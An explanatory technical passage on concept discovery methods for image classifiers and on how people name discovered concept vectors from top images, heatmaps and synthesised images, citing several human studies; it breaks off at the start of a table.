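# Naming the concepts discovered in image classifiers: why the most relevant images are not enough

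## What concept discovery returns and what it leaves out

Concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and output a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". The network computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic. A discovery method takes the numbers that one layer produces for many pictures and searches them for recurring patterns, without being given labelled examples of any concept. Researchers hope that some of the patterns correspond to things a person would recognise, such as stripes, a wheel, or snow in the background. The method returns each pattern as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a person then has to work out what the vector stands for.

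### Activations, concept vectors and concept scores

A layer with m units turns an image x into a vector f(x) of m numbers, called activations, so each image becomes a point in an m-dimensional space. In the later layers of a well-trained network, images that look alike to people tend to land close together. In a convolutional network, the type used in most early work on concepts, the activations form a grid, and each position on the grid covers a region of the image. Researchers can flatten the grid into one long vector, average over the positions to get one short vector, or keep a separate vector for each position. Vision transformers, a newer type, cut the image into square patches and keep a vector for each patch.

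A single unit often makes a poor concept because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A layer may also encode more patterns than it has units, by giving the patterns overlapping directions. Discovery methods therefore look for directions in activation space, which are fixed mixtures of units. These methods assume that networks encode human concepts as linear combinations of units, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption. A concept vector is a direction that a method returns as one concept.

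A concept score measures how strongly an image, or a region of it, expresses a concept vector. The simplest score is a dot product, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. In an invented example with four images, the layer has three units and the concept vector is v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The zebra image has activations (5, 2, 1), so its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 5.2.

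| Image | Activations | Dot product with v | Cosine similarity to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (5, 2, 1) | 5.2 | 0.95 |
| Black-and-white striped shirt | (3, 4, 6) | 4.8 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrian crossing | (4, 1, 0) | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| Brown horse | (1, 1, 7) | 1.4 | 0.20 |

The dot product ranks the images in the order zebra, shirt, crossing, horse. These four images are a very small probe dataset, the collection scored to find the top images, which are the few with the highest scores. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. It ranks the crossing above the shirt because the shirt's largest activation is in the third unit, to which v gives no weight. The order of the top images therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

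Someone who looked at the top three would probably write "stripes", but "black and white" and "strong parallel edges" fit them too. The table gives no basis for choosing among these labels.

### Testing a concept that already has a name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in which a person starts with a named concept, so there is no need to find a name later. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things, perhaps thirty from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side.

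The next step measures whether the zebra score depends on that direction. Let h be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the activations to the zebra score. For each zebra picture x, TCAV calculates the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

which is positive if a tiny step along v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive derivative. Any set of pictures yields some vector, including a set with nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

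Choosing a concept's name before finding its vector does not make the name accurate. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, women wearing neckties ranked highest. Each vector reflects whatever distinguished the analyst's example pictures from random ones, which evidently included clothing.

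In *ESSI*, a paper on image generators, Baker (2026) writes "concept → feature" for going from a named concept to a matching vector, and "feature → concept" for going from a vector to a name. Baker considers the former more important for removing unwanted content from generators, where the user already knows what to remove. Someone checking a classifier for unexpected habits doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for. As Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, the list of concepts one might ask about is endless, and people may fail to ask about the right ones. In their example, the class "basketball" in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey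 in 48. An analyst using only TCAV would have had to think of testing for jerseys first.

### Clustering image segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method that found the jerseys, explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on the network Inception-V3 as follows.

1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each into segments, groups of neighbouring pixels, three times over: into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Small pieces tend to catch textures and large ones whole objects.
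2. Resize each segment to the input size of the network, pad the rest with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Group the segments with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres (here 25) among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre. Discard clusters that are small or that draw on only one or a few images.
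5. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score, with the segments of each cluster standing in for the pictures that an analyst would otherwise have collected.

For each concept, the method returns a set of image segments, a direction in activation space and an importance score, but no name. Ghorbani and colleagues call the short captions in their figures, such as "Lava" for the class "volcano", "our subjective interpretation". In their experiments, volunteers supplied the words themselves, and the results support the claim that people can usually find a word for such a set.

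Sometimes one word fits several clusters. ACE returned three clusters of ocean surface, which the researchers describe as wavy, calm and shiny, all with similarly high TCAV scores. They leave open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should be a single cluster, and a person cannot tell which by looking at the segments. If the network does represent them differently, naming each one "ocean" loses a distinction that the network makes.

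At 25 clusters per class, before any are discarded, concept discovery on ImageNet's thousand classes would return 25,000 clusters to look through. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, a visual interface around ACE for people without machine-learning training, because the number and variety of discovered concepts made them hard to navigate. The interface groups similar concepts and lets users write their own labels.

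### Factorising the activations

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster. That is a poor fit for a picture region with fur, an ear and some grass in it. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets a region contain several concepts in different amounts. Stack the activations of n images or regions as the rows of a matrix A, with p numbers in each row. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, U with n rows and r columns and W with p rows and r columns, such that

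A ≈ UWᵀ, with every entry of U and W at least zero.

The algorithm chooses U and W to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The user picks r, the number of concepts. Each column of W is a concept vector, and the entry of U in row i and column j is the score of region i on concept j. Because the entries of U and W can't be negative, concepts can't cancel one another, which encourages a breakdown into parts.

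*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE, the first of two well-known versions. In ICE, each row of A is one position on the activation grid of one image. Each concept therefore has a score at every position, which gives a heatmap, and the average of these scores is the concept's score for the image. ICE shows the highest-scoring images with the strongest regions highlighted. Zhang and colleagues present the graded scores as an advantage over ACE, in which a segment either belongs to a concept or doesn't.

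CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead cuts random crops from the images and averages the activations over each crop. It uses all the images that the classifier *predicts* to be of a class, right or wrong, because using only the correct ones would hide the classifier's mistakes. To score a new image with activations g(x), CRAFT holds W fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients u that minimise ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖². Unlike the dot product in the zebra example, this method fits all the vectors in W jointly to the same activations, so the score on one concept can drop merely because W contains a similar one. If a concept makes no sense to the person looking at it, CRAFT can take the top-scoring 10% of crops for that concept and factorise them again at an earlier layer to look for sub-concepts.

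The CRAFT paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which the network ResNet50 classifies as "shovel". Fel and colleagues trace the error to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". People who shovel snow often wear ski pants, and the astronaut's suit looks similar. But the factorisation produced only two columns of W and a set of scores, and people supplied the words after looking at crops. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shortcoming shared by ACE, ICE and CRAFT: the factors come without names, a human must label each one, and nothing guarantees that the label will hold from one image to the next.

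### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. It usually works across a whole dataset, where ACE and CRAFT go class by class. In the one that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, each image patch arrives as a vector x of 768 activations. An encoder turns it into a vector z of 8,192 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the original from z:

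z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors of constants, all set by training. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the average size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the K largest entries instead of using a penalty. *Position* (2025) explains that few entries should be non-zero because a dataset may span many concepts while any single image has only a few.

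Each of the 8,192 entries is a latent. For latent k, the concept vector is the k-th column of the decoder matrix W_dec, and z_k is the concept score of the patch. The score is computed using a row of the encoder matrix, which need not point in the same direction as the concept vector. That row and its constant determine when the latent switches on, while the concept vector describes what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

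Ranking images requires combining each image's patch scores into one score. *ConceptScope* (2025) averages over the patches, while Chiaburu and colleagues take the maximum when they need a single score per image. Suppose an image has 196 patches, and a latent scores 9.8 on a small badge in one patch and zero elsewhere. The image's average is 0.05. A second image, with a faint texture that scores 1 on every patch, averages 1. Taking the maximum ranks the badge image higher, while averaging ranks the texture image higher, so the method affects which pictures a person sees when naming the latent.

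The aircraft SAE reproduces activations very well, with an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images, where 1 would be perfect, but this measures only reconstruction. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a large set of vectors, nearly at right angles to each other and with only a few in use at a time, may be necessary for human-interpretable concepts but doesn't guarantee them. Tests against known answers give better evidence. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked whether latents match the labelled objects in ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes, and SAEs did better than k-means and two kinds of matrix factorisation on almost all measures. In that test the annotations already supplied the names. Without annotations, somebody has to examine the latents to name them, and *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language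 Models* (2026) notes that an SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, too many to name by hand.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats all three methods as ways of solving the same problem, which is to approximate the activations A by a matrix of scores times a matrix of concept vectors. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means requires each row of scores to have a single 1 and otherwise zeros; NMF forbids negative entries; an SAE computes the scores with an encoder and allows only a few to be non-zero. The constraint affects which vectors are found. On ResNet50, k-means had a larger reconstruction error than NMF (0.66 against 0.57) but gave more consistent vectors when the researchers repeated the search on different subsets of the images. A name therefore belongs to one vector from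 one run of one method. The objective that these methods minimise contains activations, scores and vectors, but no term for language.

### The interpretation gap

The interpretation gap is the difference between having a concept vector with its top images and knowing what the vector responds to. Anyone who names the vector, with a word or short description, is claiming to know what it responds to. *Position* gives a useful standard for this claim, which is that the values of an interpretable feature correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that standard, the name "stripes" would be right only if high-scoring images had stripes and low-scoring images did not.

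Three questions are worth keeping apart here. What do the images share? Does the vector respond to that? Does the classifier use it?

A person can look at the images and try to work out what they share, but often finds several candidates, as with the zebra, the shirt and the crossing.

It is harder to tell whether the vector responds to a given candidate, because properties tend to occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two latents that activate on nearly identical images and regions. When they turned each latent up and down and reconstructed the image, one changed whether a pattern was present and the other changed how dense it was. Anyone naming the two latents from their top images would very likely have given them the same name.

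A classifier uses a concept only if the concept affects its output. A vector might respond only to grass and still barely affect the class scores. Fel and colleagues warn in the CRAFT paper that concepts which make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses, so they built a measure of each concept's importance. They multiply the concept scores by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, run them through the remaining layers, and estimate how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for, alone and in combination with the others. *VisionLogic* (2025) similarly criticizes concept explanations for often relying on correlational evidence.

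These importance measures apply to the vector, regardless of its name. In the astronaut case, they support the claim that two particular columns of W pushed the network towards "shovel". They would be the same if the right description of one column were "bulky white fabric" instead of "ski pants".

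## Choosing which images to show for a concept

In the astronaut case, people looked at crops and named the concept "ski pants". If they had seen whole photographs, they might have named it "person shovelling snow". Whoever builds the display has to decide which images to score, what number to rank them by, how many to show and from which part of the ranking, and how much of each image to show. All of these decisions affect which names people think of.

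### Whole images, crops and heatmaps

Whole images show a concept's surroundings, but the concept may fill only a small part of each one. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of showing the same top images for one unit. The first shows the whole images, and it is hard to see what they have in common. The second crops each image to the receptive field of the most active position, which is the area of the image that can influence the activation there. The third lays a heatmap over the crops, which highlights the orange and red parts. The fourth blacks out everything where the heatmap is below 40% of its maximum, which leaves little besides those parts.

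Someone who saw only the last version would probably write "orange-red" within seconds. The mask removes clutter, but it can also remove evidence against that name. If the unit responded to orange-red only on animals, and the heatmap gave most of its weight to the colour, the mask would hide the animals. Cropping to the full receptive field is safer because nothing outside it can have affected the activation. This doesn't work for single patches in a vision transformer, whose layers mix information from across the whole image, so a patch shown alone may lack what made its score high. CRAFT avoids this problem by running each crop through the network separately, so the score depends only on what the person sees.

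Heatmaps help most when people would otherwise overlook the concept. Many ImageNet photographs carry a faint white watermark, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest that people checking the dataset missed it because it is hard to see. Someone shown whole photographs of safes would name the concept "safe", but the heatmap marks a thin band of lettering across the middle.

### The probe dataset and the part of the ranking on show

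A vector that responds to traffic cones will produce misleading top images if the probe dataset contains no traffic cones. If every image shows a zebra, the top images will share stripes, but also hooves and grass. Adding images of striped shirts and pedestrian crossings provides examples of stripes without zebras. But an analyst who wants to know what a vector contributes to the class "zebra" may learn little from those images.

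The top nine of ImageNet's 1.2 million images are about one in 133,000, so they are extreme cases, and a larger probe dataset makes them more extreme. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much it helps to show more top images. Participants looked at reference images for one unit of the network Inception V1, then at two new photographs, one among those that activate the unit most and one among those that activate it least. They had to pick the one that activates it more, so guessing would give 50%. In an experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 73% with a single top photograph as reference and 91% with nine top photographs and nine of the weakest. Accuracy tended to rise both with the number of photographs and with the addition of weak ones.

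The weakest images suit this task unusually well because the wrong answer also comes from the weak end of the range. They are less useful for a sparse autoencoder, where most images score exactly zero on any given latent. The "weakest nine" would then be an arbitrary selection from the many images tied at zero, and would mainly show what the dataset looks like in general.

A hard negative, which resembles the top images but has a low concept score, is more informative. Suppose the top images are again a zebra, a striped shirt and a pedestrian crossing. A low score for a brown horse rules out almost nothing, but a low score for a panda counts against "black and white", and a low score for a grey radiator counts against "strong parallel edges". To find hard negatives, the analyst needs a separate measure of resemblance, because the concept score alone can't distinguish a panda from any other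 low-scoring picture.

Typical images, from the middle of the scores above zero, show what the vector responds to at moderate strength, which may differ from what the top images show. A short list of strong images can also miss some of their variety. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a unit for apples, which might respond to green, yellow and red ones, whole or cut in half. If the red ones score highest, a person who sees only the top few would write "red apple". The same paper also describes an earlier remedy, which clusters the strong images by their activations so that a display can draw from each cluster. But the person then has more images to look at, and the clustering algorithm determines what counts as a variant.

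### Ranking by relevance to the classifier's output

An image can have a high concept score even if the classifier doesn't use the concept. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by relevance, which is how much the unit contributes to a class score on each image.

Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends an older technique for tracing a prediction back to the pixels. The computation first runs forwards. Unit j in one layer receives z_ij = a_i w_ij from each unit i in the layer below, where a_i is an activation and w_ij a weight, and adds these inputs up to get z_j. The computation then runs backwards, starting from a class score, which counts as the relevance of that output. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j down in proportion to what it received:

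R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A unit's relevance is the sum of everything passed down to it, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At a chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every unit except the one under study to zero, then continues down to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of that unit's contribution to the class being explained. To rank images, Achtibat and colleagues either add up the unit's relevance over all positions in an image or take the largest value, and they show the images with the highest results. They work with single units, which are concept vectors with one non-zero entry.

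An invented network shows how the two rankings can differ. One unit, s, responds to thin white strokes, and another, f, responds to fur. A later unit computes h = ReLU(s − f), and the score for the class "safe" is 2h. When s is larger than f, the relevance of s is s/(s − f) × 2(s − f) = 2s. When f is at least as large as s, h and the class score are both zero, so no relevance flows back.

| Image | Strokes, s | Fur, f | Score for "safe" | Relevance of s |
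|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma's whiskers | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitten's whiskers | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe with a large watermark | 6 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Safe with a small watermark | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The relevance of 12 exceeds the class score of 10 because the fur unit has a relevance of −2 on the same image. A display of the two strongest activations would contain only whiskers, and a display of the two highest relevances would contain only watermarks. The two rankings differ because of the later unit. If the class score were 2s, relevance would be 2s on every image and the rankings would be identical.

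Achtibat and colleagues studied the units in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, that were most relevant to the watermark in a photograph of a safe. They concluded from the images that activated these units most that the units respond to white strokes. When they looked instead at the images where the units were most relevant, they concluded that the network uses them to detect white strokes in written characters. They also ranked images for one of these units separately for each class. Watermarks appeared again for "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", but the network used the unit to recognise whiskers for "puma" and the web itself for "spiderweb".

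Both names seem right to me as far as they go, but they answer different questions.

 "White strokes" describes what the units respond to, and "written characters" describes what the classifier uses them for when the class is "safe".

Relevance can also distinguish concepts that look alike when judged by activation. Achtibat and colleagues examined four units in VGG-16 that all activate on buttons and keys, so an analyst who ranked images by activation might well have named all four "buttons". On a picture of a remote control, the two units for round buttons counted towards the correct class, a unit for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance despite being active. On a picture of a laptop, the pattern was almost the opposite.

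Ranking images by relevance requires the analyst to pick a class first, so the display will miss any use of the vector that matters only for other classes. The order also depends on which of several rules the analyst uses to pass relevance backwards.

Achtibat and colleagues compared CRP with other explanation methods, using 25 crowdworkers per method. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP heatmaps and example images, people recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, the figures were 75% and 53%. These results support adding examples to heatmaps, but they don't show that relevance picks better examples than activation, because no group saw examples ranked by activation.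 People's impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the CRP display the least clear, and the most confident group, which used a different heatmap method, scored close to chance.

### Ranking images when a concept has several directions

Taking a dot product with v requires the concept to be a single vector. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) instead define a concept as a subspace, which contains every linear combination of several basis vectors (two basis vectors span a plane, for example). They collect activation vectors from many image positions and group those that lie in a common subspace. The directions along which a group's vectors vary most become the basis of the concept.

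To score a new position, they split its activation vector φ into one component for each concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers:

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ^rest

The length of the component φˡ at a position measures how strongly that position expresses concept l. Images are ranked by the greatest length at any of their positions.

Suppose the concept in the zebra example is the plane of the first two units, and the third unit is the remainder. The zebra has activations (5, 2, 1), so its component is (5, 2, 0), with length √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4. The shirt's component has length 5.0, the crossing's 4.1 and the horse's 1.4, so the order is the same as before. But Vielhaben and colleagues also divide the component lengths in each image by the length of that image's longest activation vector. If each image had only one position, the lengths would become 0.98 for the zebra, 0.64 for the shirt,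 1.00 for the crossing and 0.20 for the horse, and the crossing would rank first.

Ranking images by the length of their component in the plane ignores the component's direction. Images with components (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) tie, even if the first unit responds to stripes and the second to dots. The top images would mix striped and dotted things, and a person might think the concept is polysemantic or label it "repeating pattern". Sorting the top images by direction within the plane would separate the two kinds.

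Relevance is easy to compute at the last layer before the output, where a class score is w · φ plus a constant. Each concept contributes φˡ · w, and these contributions and the remainder's add up to the class score, apart from the constant. For a concept with one direction c, the component is a multiple of c, so relevance equals that multiple times c · w. Since c · w is the same for every image, activation and relevance rank images in the same order at this layer whenever c · w is positive. The two orders can differ when the concept is a plane. For example, if w = (1, −1, 0), the zebra and the crossing each have a relevance of 3, the horse 0 and the shirt −1. The shirt is now last, although it came second by unscaled length.

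Vielhaben and colleagues report needing considerably fewer subspaces than single directions to account for the same share of the model's predictions. That leaves fewer concepts to name, but each name has to fit a more varied set of images.

### Photographs compared with synthesised images

A row of dog photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or to their whole faces, because the two appear together. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this problem by generating a new image. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. On its own, this produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking patterns. Supporters of feature visualisation hoped that the finished image would isolate what causes the activation.

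Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple baseline for judging these synthesised images, but the photographs helped people more. In their first experiment, ten people chose the strong photograph correctly 92% of the time after seeing top and bottom photographs, and 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. In the second experiment, with 23 people, the accuracies were 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

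These figures show that a unit's top photographs help people recognise other photographs that activate it strongly. The test was fairly easy, because each pair came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues caution that less extreme pairs might give different results. People also didn't need to identify the exact property that activated the unit. If a unit responded only to dogs' eyes, looking for a dog would usually be enough to choose correctly.

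In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to finding the cause of a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit and covered a different place in each with a square of grey-brown or a similar average colour.

The square had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The study involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 assigned to each kind of display in the main experiment.

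| Reference images | Borowski and colleagues: pick the strong photograph | Zimmermann and colleagues: pick the less harmful square |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 82% | 67% |
| Top photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

On this task, the advantage of photographs disappeared, and neither kind of image helped much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The two researchers who designed the test scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Scores stayed in the same range for both, so even pointing people to the right part of each reference image brought no measurable gain. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to yellow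 and black, but close to chance on many others.

The difficulty of this task depends on where the squares go. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, a 2023 paper on a newer way of synthesising images, used this task with 191 participants.

 Its appendix notes that the covered area often fell on the background, which made the answer trivial.

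*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes a large experiment on nine networks, in which people again judged units from images. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the results, and the latest models in the comparison appeared harder to interpret than older ones.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a different problem with synthesised images. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image and routes the computation accordingly. A unit in the altered network can respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised image shows a doughnut. The unit's top photographs would still show feathers, since its behaviour on photographs stayed the same. Altering the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy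 on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that synthesised images and photographs largely activate different paths in unaltered networks.

### Showing parts and their variants together

These comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, and the two accuracy tests above used single units of one convolutional network. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) combines several of the choices in one display. It trains a concept layer on top of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The layer has 1,024 concepts, uses at most 16 in any image, and assigns each location to exactly one of them. Visualisations of the concepts are online.

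For a given image, DisParQ first displays a map that divides the picture into regions, such as a bird's head, wings and tail, with one concept for each region. Next to the map, it shows regions from other images with the same concepts. For each region, DisParQ also subtracts the concept's reference vector from the region's average activation and stores the difference as a code, which Pardyl and colleagues call an attribute. The display can therefore group examples of a "wheel" concept by type of wheel, whereas a plain list of top images might show only one type.

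The attributes also matter for naming. When Pardyl and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the output fell by 12.2 percentage points. A one-word name such as "wheel" covers the concept but leaves out these attributes, which the classifier evidently uses.

To explain a prediction, the display lists the concepts that affect it most. DisParQ measures each concept's effect by removing it from the description of the image and recomputing the class score. In the published examples, the four largest effects account for 56% to 100% of the total drop in the score. This ranking of concepts within one image complements the ranking of images within one concept.

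Giving each location a single concept makes the map easy to read but hides overlap, since a patch with both fur and stripes gets only one of those labels. The system also builds a new representation for classifiers to use, so its display can't be applied directly to the concept vectors of an existing classifier.

Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people examples of a concept and asked them to pick the matching part from four regions of a new image. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, compared with 60% and 53% for two other concept methods and 25% expected from guessing. They also rated the DisParQ concepts as the most consistent of the three, even though they matched nearly a third of them to the wrong part. The study compared ways of finding concepts rather than ways of displaying them, so it can't show how much the maps or the attributes helped.

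## Reading a name off the images, and what it costs

Someone who names a concept vector from its top images judges that the images belong together and that a certain word fits what they share. People agree almost perfectly on whether images belong together, but much less on the word.

### Finding the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 participants, to test both judgements on concepts from ACE, their method of clustering image segments. In the first, each question showed six images, and participants had to find the one that was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones.

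In the second experiment, participants first chose the more meaningful of two sets of segments. One set contained four segments from a single concept, and the other contained four random segments from images of the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their chosen set in one word. On average, 56% of participants gave the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and the two most frequent words together covered 77% of the answers.

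For one set, 19 of 30 people wrote "human" or "person", 8 wrote "face" or "head", and 3 wrote none of these. Two of the 30 people, picked at random, would have given the same answer only about 46% of the time.

Ghorbani and colleagues take the results as evidence that ACE's concepts have consistent verbal meanings across people. The one-word limit probably made people look more divided than they were, since anyone who wanted to write "human faces" had to drop a word. "Person" and "face" are also compatible, because a human face always belongs to a person. But the two names imply different scores on the vector for some images. A photograph of someone from behind shows a person but no face, so it should score high if "person" is the right name and low if "face" is.

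The intruder test can't reveal this kind of disagreement. Suppose five segments show faces and the intruder shows a wheel. None of the names "person", "face" and "skin" fits the wheel, so three people who each had a different name in mind would all answer correctly. Their answers would differ only if the intruder fitted some of the names but not others, as the back of someone's head fits "person" but not "face". So people can agree almost perfectly that images belong together and still disagree widely about what they show.

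### Learning a group from images or from words

Another weakness of counting matching words is that everybody could agree on a bad name. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) instead measure how well people can recognise further members of a group of images. They call the group learnable if people can do this after seeing a few examples, and describable if people can do it after reading a short description.

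In each task, a participant sees ten random images from a group, followed by two new images. One of the new images belongs to the group and the other doesn't, and the participant has to say which is which. The learnability of the group X_c is

C(X_c) = E[z = h(X̂_c, x_z, x_(1−z))],

where X̂_c is the set of ten examples, x_0 is the new image from the group and x_1 is the one from outside it. A coin toss z decides the order in which the two appear, and h is the participant's guess at the coin toss. The expression is just the share of correct guesses, and guessing blindly gives 50%. For describability, a text D_c replaces the ten examples:

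C(X_c, D_c) = E[z = h(D_c, x_z, x_(1−z))].

For the descriptions, Laina and colleagues let each person do only one task per group per day, so that nobody could work out the group from the test images themselves.

The groups came from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, that learn from ImageNet photographs without using the labels. SeLa sorts the images into 3,000 groups itself, and the researchers got the same number from MoCo by running k-means on its activations. The figures don't apply directly to a classifier's concept vectors, because these are groups of whole images from networks that don't classify. The test can still be used on concept vectors. Laina and colleagues point out that thresholding a unit's activation also produces a group, and thresholding a concept score would work the same way.

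To see how mixed a group is, they calculate its purity from the ImageNet labels of its images:

Π(X_c) = 1 − H / log 1000.

H is the entropy of the labels. It is zero if all the images share one label and grows as the labels spread out. A group with ten equally common labels has a purity of 0.67, and one with a hundred has a purity of 0.33.

The researchers also varied the wrong answer, which was either a random image from outside the group or a hard negative, meaning an image from the other group with the most similar average activations. The table gives results for three of the seven purity bands. Each percentage is based on 600 answers (ten groups, 20 tasks per group and three people per task).

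| Network and purity | Ten images, random negative | Ten images, hard negative | Human-written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

Across the bands, accuracy with images ranged from 72% to 100% for random negatives and from 55% to 75% for hard ones. Participants also disagreed with one another about the hard negatives. Their agreement was between 0.07 and 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For random negatives, it was above 0.75 in every band except SeLa's lowest.

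Part of the drop comes from the way the networks grouped the images. With 3,000 groups for a dataset of 1,000 labels, a group's nearest neighbour often shows the same thing, and Laina and colleagues warn that a low score against hard negatives doesn't mean a group is incoherent. SeLa has several groups of snow leopards, some with portraits and some with full-body views, and separate groups for indoor and beach volleyball. Naming all the leopard groups "snow leopard" would lose the distinction between portraits and full-body views, just as naming all three of ACE's water clusters "ocean" would lose the differences between them.

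Groups of moderate purity were easy to learn. One consisted of images of babies, although its most common ImageNet label was "bassinet", a type of baby bed. Anyone looking at the images can name the group "baby", but a method limited to ImageNet's labels could not.

### What a description keeps and loses

Descriptions written by people did nearly as well as the images in most bands, with accuracies from 78% to 99%. In SeLa's most mixed band they did better, at 84% against 72%. Laina and colleagues explain that some of these groups consist of blurry or grainy pictures, which the words "low quality photo" convey faster than ten examples do. But in MoCo's most mixed band, accuracy was more than 11 percentage points lower when people had only the description.

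Even a correct name can be misunderstood. For 20 ordinary ImageNet classes, participants scored 99.0% with example images and 95.6% with the class name. One of these classes is "admiral", a kind of butterfly, but someone who read only the name could reasonably have thought it meant a naval officer.

A high score with random negatives is weak evidence that a description is right. Suppose a group of striped things, 90% of them black and white, is wrongly named "black and white". Suppose also that 2% of random images from outside the group are black and white, and that people guess at random when the name fits both images or neither.

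| Outcome for the name "black and white" | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
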